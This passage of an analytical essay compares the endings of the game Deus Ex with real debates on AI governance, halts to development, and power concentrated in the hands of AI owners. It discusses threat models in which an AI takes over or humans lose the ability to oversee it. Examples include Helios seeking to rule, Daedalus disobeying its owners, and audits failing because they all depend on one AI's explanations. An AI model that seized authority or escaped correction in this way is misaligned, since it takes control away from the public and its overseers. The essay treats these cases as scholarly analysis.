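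He also thought secrecy would make a disaster worse. If a plague escaped in a society that restricted knowledge, only a few approved researchers could work on a cure, while in an open society anyone with the skill could help. His example was the Morris worm, a program that shut down nearly a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988. Scientists at several universities took it apart within 12 hours, and Berkeley released a full repair for its own system three hours later.

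Pacotti feared that laws against dangerous knowledge would create a class of "information shepherds" who meant well at first. His example of such a society was the world of *Deus Ex*, where a few people hoard the cure for a plague. The game's Morgan Everett would fit his description of a shepherd.

The comparison with the worm is weaker than Pacotti suggests. A software patch can reach every machine almost at once, but a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and deliver. Publication also gives more potential attackers the knowledge they need. If one person in a million would release a plague given the knowledge, a thousand approved researchers would probably include no such person, but a billion readers would include about a thousand, and the defenders would have to stop them all. Pacotti admits that attack may turn out to be much easier than defence, "in which case we are doomed", but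 still thinks publication offers the best chance. If attack is that much easier, publication might itself cause the disaster.

Weaver (2003) posted the essay to the technology site Slashdot under the title *Deus Ex Writer Discusses 'Dangerous Technology'*, and it attracted 479 comments. One reader asked what a pleasant police state was, because Weaver had mentioned police states "both pleasant and not-so-pleasant".

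### Could an AI like Helios have a right to rule?

The game's three choices can still be compared with current arguments about AI, but the resemblances below are not evidence that the game influenced those arguments.

The merger with Helios would give a single AI authority over everyone. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a far more modest arrangement, in which a superintelligent AI governs within fixed limits. Rost argues that theories of government all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind, which lets citizens follow a ruler's reasons, notice abuses and judge results. Citizens may be unable to do any of this if the ruler is vastly more capable than they are.

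Rost sets six tests, and an arrangement that fails any of them is inadequate. The authority must be legitimate and accountable, and people must be able to correct it or shut it down and to contest what it does effectively. Its powers must extend no further than necessary, and it must cope with failure without collapsing. The limited AI fails four of these tests. Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of the failures, the extent of its powers and its lack of resilience. Citizens also couldn't understand its reasons or effectively contest its decisions, and Rost thinks these two failures call for new political theory. Helios, which wants to administer the whole world, would do worse on these tests.

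Helios's main argument for ruling is that it would govern better than people do. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know far better than a patient whether he needs an operation, but that doesn't entitle her to operate without asking him. Denton tells Helios that people should struggle through their own disagreements, but he could have accepted that Helios would govern brilliantly and still asked who had appointed it.

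The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave rulers a more promising defence. He argued that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. They don't need to understand its reasoning as long as they can check its record. Helios could try to earn authority this way by ending the Gray Death. Rost objects that people would still need an independent way to judge how well it had done.

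People might also stop checking an AI that keeps being right. In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) expects them to come to trust a superintelligent AI as they trust a cheap calculator, whose multiplication nobody checks. He imagines an AI that has already wiped out several diseases and then, during a terrible pandemic, proposes sacrificing a small part of the population to save millions. Many people might accept this because of its record, although curing diseases doesn't show that it is right about whom to sacrifice. Uyar offers no evidence about how people would behave, only a thought experiment, but the same problem could arise if Helios governed.

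Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. Suppose a court, an auditor, a newspaper and a parliament each have an even chance of spotting a bad decision by a central bank. If their chances are independent, only one bad decision in sixteen gets past all four. But if all four can judge a decision only by asking the same AI to explain it, they will tend to be fooled by the same decisions, and up to half of the bad ones could get through.

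Merging with Denton doesn't solve this, because it makes the ruler partly human but no easier for anyone else to understand. JC's plan in the sequel comes closer because it addresses Rost's problem directly. He would enhance everyone to try to bring the ruled nearer to the ruler's level, but Helios would still have the final say.

Real attempts to give AI a share in government have been much smaller. Inoue's 2026 workshop paper, *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, mentions an AI minister in Albania and the 2024 election for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in which Victor Miller promised to govern using a chatbot called VIC. Miller lost. Cheyenne's voters were able to reject rule by AI, whereas in the game, set in 2052, only Denton has that choice.

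### Is Tong's plan like a halt to AI development?

Tong wants to destroy Helios and the network it runs on. The closest real proposals are to stop building more powerful AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how different groups imagine the future of AI, describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as wanting to halt or strictly regulate AI development before it becomes unmanageable. The institute is an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The idea has wider support. Rost notes that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

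These proposals would leave telephones, hospitals and the internet working. Sick people might wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped find, but the doctor at New York's free clinic could still order supplies. A government could also lift a halt later, whereas Tong's villagers would have to rebuild the world's communications first.

A halt would need the kind of international cooperation that Tong wants to make impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for global coordination, but Tong thinks that any worldwide system will eventually serve whoever seizes it. His plan is easier to carry out, since one man can do it in an afternoon. A halt would have to last for years, and every country would need some assurance that the others weren't cheating.

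Pacotti's objection to Joy applies here, because a halt might stop only the law-abiding while others work in secret. The objection has been less convincing for advanced AI than for viruses, since the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods had recently contributed more than added computing power to the growth in models' capabilities. If that continues, developers may be able to build dangerous systems with equipment that is easier to hide.

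Kaplan was responding to a more moderate idea from OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, had proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

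If they mean what they say, they would refuse to merge with Helios, but they wouldn't join Tong either. Their plan slows AI down without destroying anything and, unlike Tong's, depends on measurement. They suggested judging models by how well the models predict text. Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Somebody would also have to decide which safeguards were adequate. If the companies decided this themselves, the public would have to trust the people who profit from passing each limit.

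### Who would control an obedient AI?

Everett's ending leaves a few people in control of the machines. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Carvalho, introduces the same danger with an animated film in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt stands for the small elite that could come to own AI, though most viewers would say it stands for AI itself. The paper argues that it isn't enough for humans to control the machines if nobody controls those humans.

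Carvalho describes how power could become concentrated, which he presents as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. In his scenario, governments that want economic growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb much of the rest of the economy, including energy and transport, and then become partners of the security services. By that point they can cripple a country or ruin a competitor by refusing it access to AI.

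Bob Page follows part of this route with the Aquinas protocol, and Everett then proposes to inherit the network that everybody depends on. The main difference is that Page and Everett work in secret, while Carvalho's elite could consist of well-known companies with government contracts. People might know who had power over them and still be unable to do anything about it.

The game is more optimistic than Carvalho in that Page's conspiracy still needs people, and they keep leaving it. Paul Denton changes sides, Gary Savage's scientists walk out of Area 51, and Alex Jacobson eventually arms Daedalus. Carvalho fears that AI and robots could free the powerful from depending on everyone else. Rulers would then have little reason to pay for schools or share their wealth, and would no longer worry about strikes or mutinies. Pacotti had the same change in mind when he said that new conspirators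 would have to reckon with automation.

Page's AIs desert him as well. Majestic 12 would have been much harder to defeat if Daedalus had kept obeying orders. Researchers who make AI more obedient reduce the risk of a machine seizing power, but unless somebody also restrains its owners, they make the position of a man like Page or Everett more secure. To restrain owners, Carvalho recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions. Everett's plan allows neither, since under it the Illuminati have no competitors left and the public doesn't know they exist.

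### What the game leaves out

Most real proposals involve governments, agreements between countries, inspections, or several AIs at once. The game contains versions of all of these, but Denton cannot choose any of them at the end.

Elected governments already let unelected experts, such as central bankers and regulators, make decisions that most voters couldn't make themselves. Rost explains that this works because a legislature can watch these experts, judge their performance and take the power back. An AI with a narrow job, such as planning deliveries of the cure, might operate under the same conditions as long as officials could understand and check its work. Rost warns that there would be constant pressure to give it more to do, because it would also be better than any human institution at the next job. Officials could still refuse. The game doesn't offer Denton this kind of limited delegation,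 because he can only give Helios everything or nothing.

International inspectors do appear in the game, but as villains. In Salon, Pacotti presents UNATCO's world as the kind of future that plans like Joy's could lead to. The game is a fair warning to anyone designing an AI treaty, since inspectors who can go anywhere give power to whoever controls them. But UNATCO was dangerous largely because it worked in secret. Pacotti borrowed a better model from the science-fiction writer David Brin, who imagined two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures, and in the other, everybody can, including pictures of the police. AI inspectors could similarly publish their findings and submit to inspection by rival governments, although they would have to keep secret any details that would help people build dangerous systems.

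The game has two competing AIs for a few missions, until Daedalus and Icarus merge. Inoue sorts possible futures with the help of Aristotle, who classified governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for everyone's benefit or their own. The game's endings fit the classification quite well:

| Who rules | For everyone's benefit | For the rulers' benefit | Closest ending |
|---|---|---|---|
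| One | Monarchy | Tyranny | Merger with Helios |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy | Rule by the Illuminati |
| Many | Polity | Mob rule | Tong's villages |

The second and third rows differ from anything Denton can choose because Inoue's rulers include AIs. In the second, several companies or countries compete, each with its own superintelligent AI. Inoue expects them mostly to neglect everyone else, and thinks cooperation would require something like a stronger version of the treaties against spreading nuclear weapons. Of the three, this is the closest to 2026, when several American and Chinese companies are building rival systems. In the third, many AIs, people and companies depend on one another and have to compromise. Inoue considers this the most promising, arguing that an AI would avoid wrecking a system it needed for its own goals. That seems too hopeful, since Majestic 12 treated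 its guards and technicians abominably even though it needed them. An AI might also look after the people it relied on and ignore the rest.

The game also doesn't let Denton delay his choice. Page is hours from merging with Helios, so Denton can't commission a study, wait for an election or try an arrangement for a year. Real governments may face emergencies too, but if Pacotti was right about how AI takes over decisions, they will mostly face a long series of small choices, many of which they can reconsider. In Utah, for example, doctors can see how the first 100 patients fared before the AI prescribes for the next 400 without consulting a doctor first.
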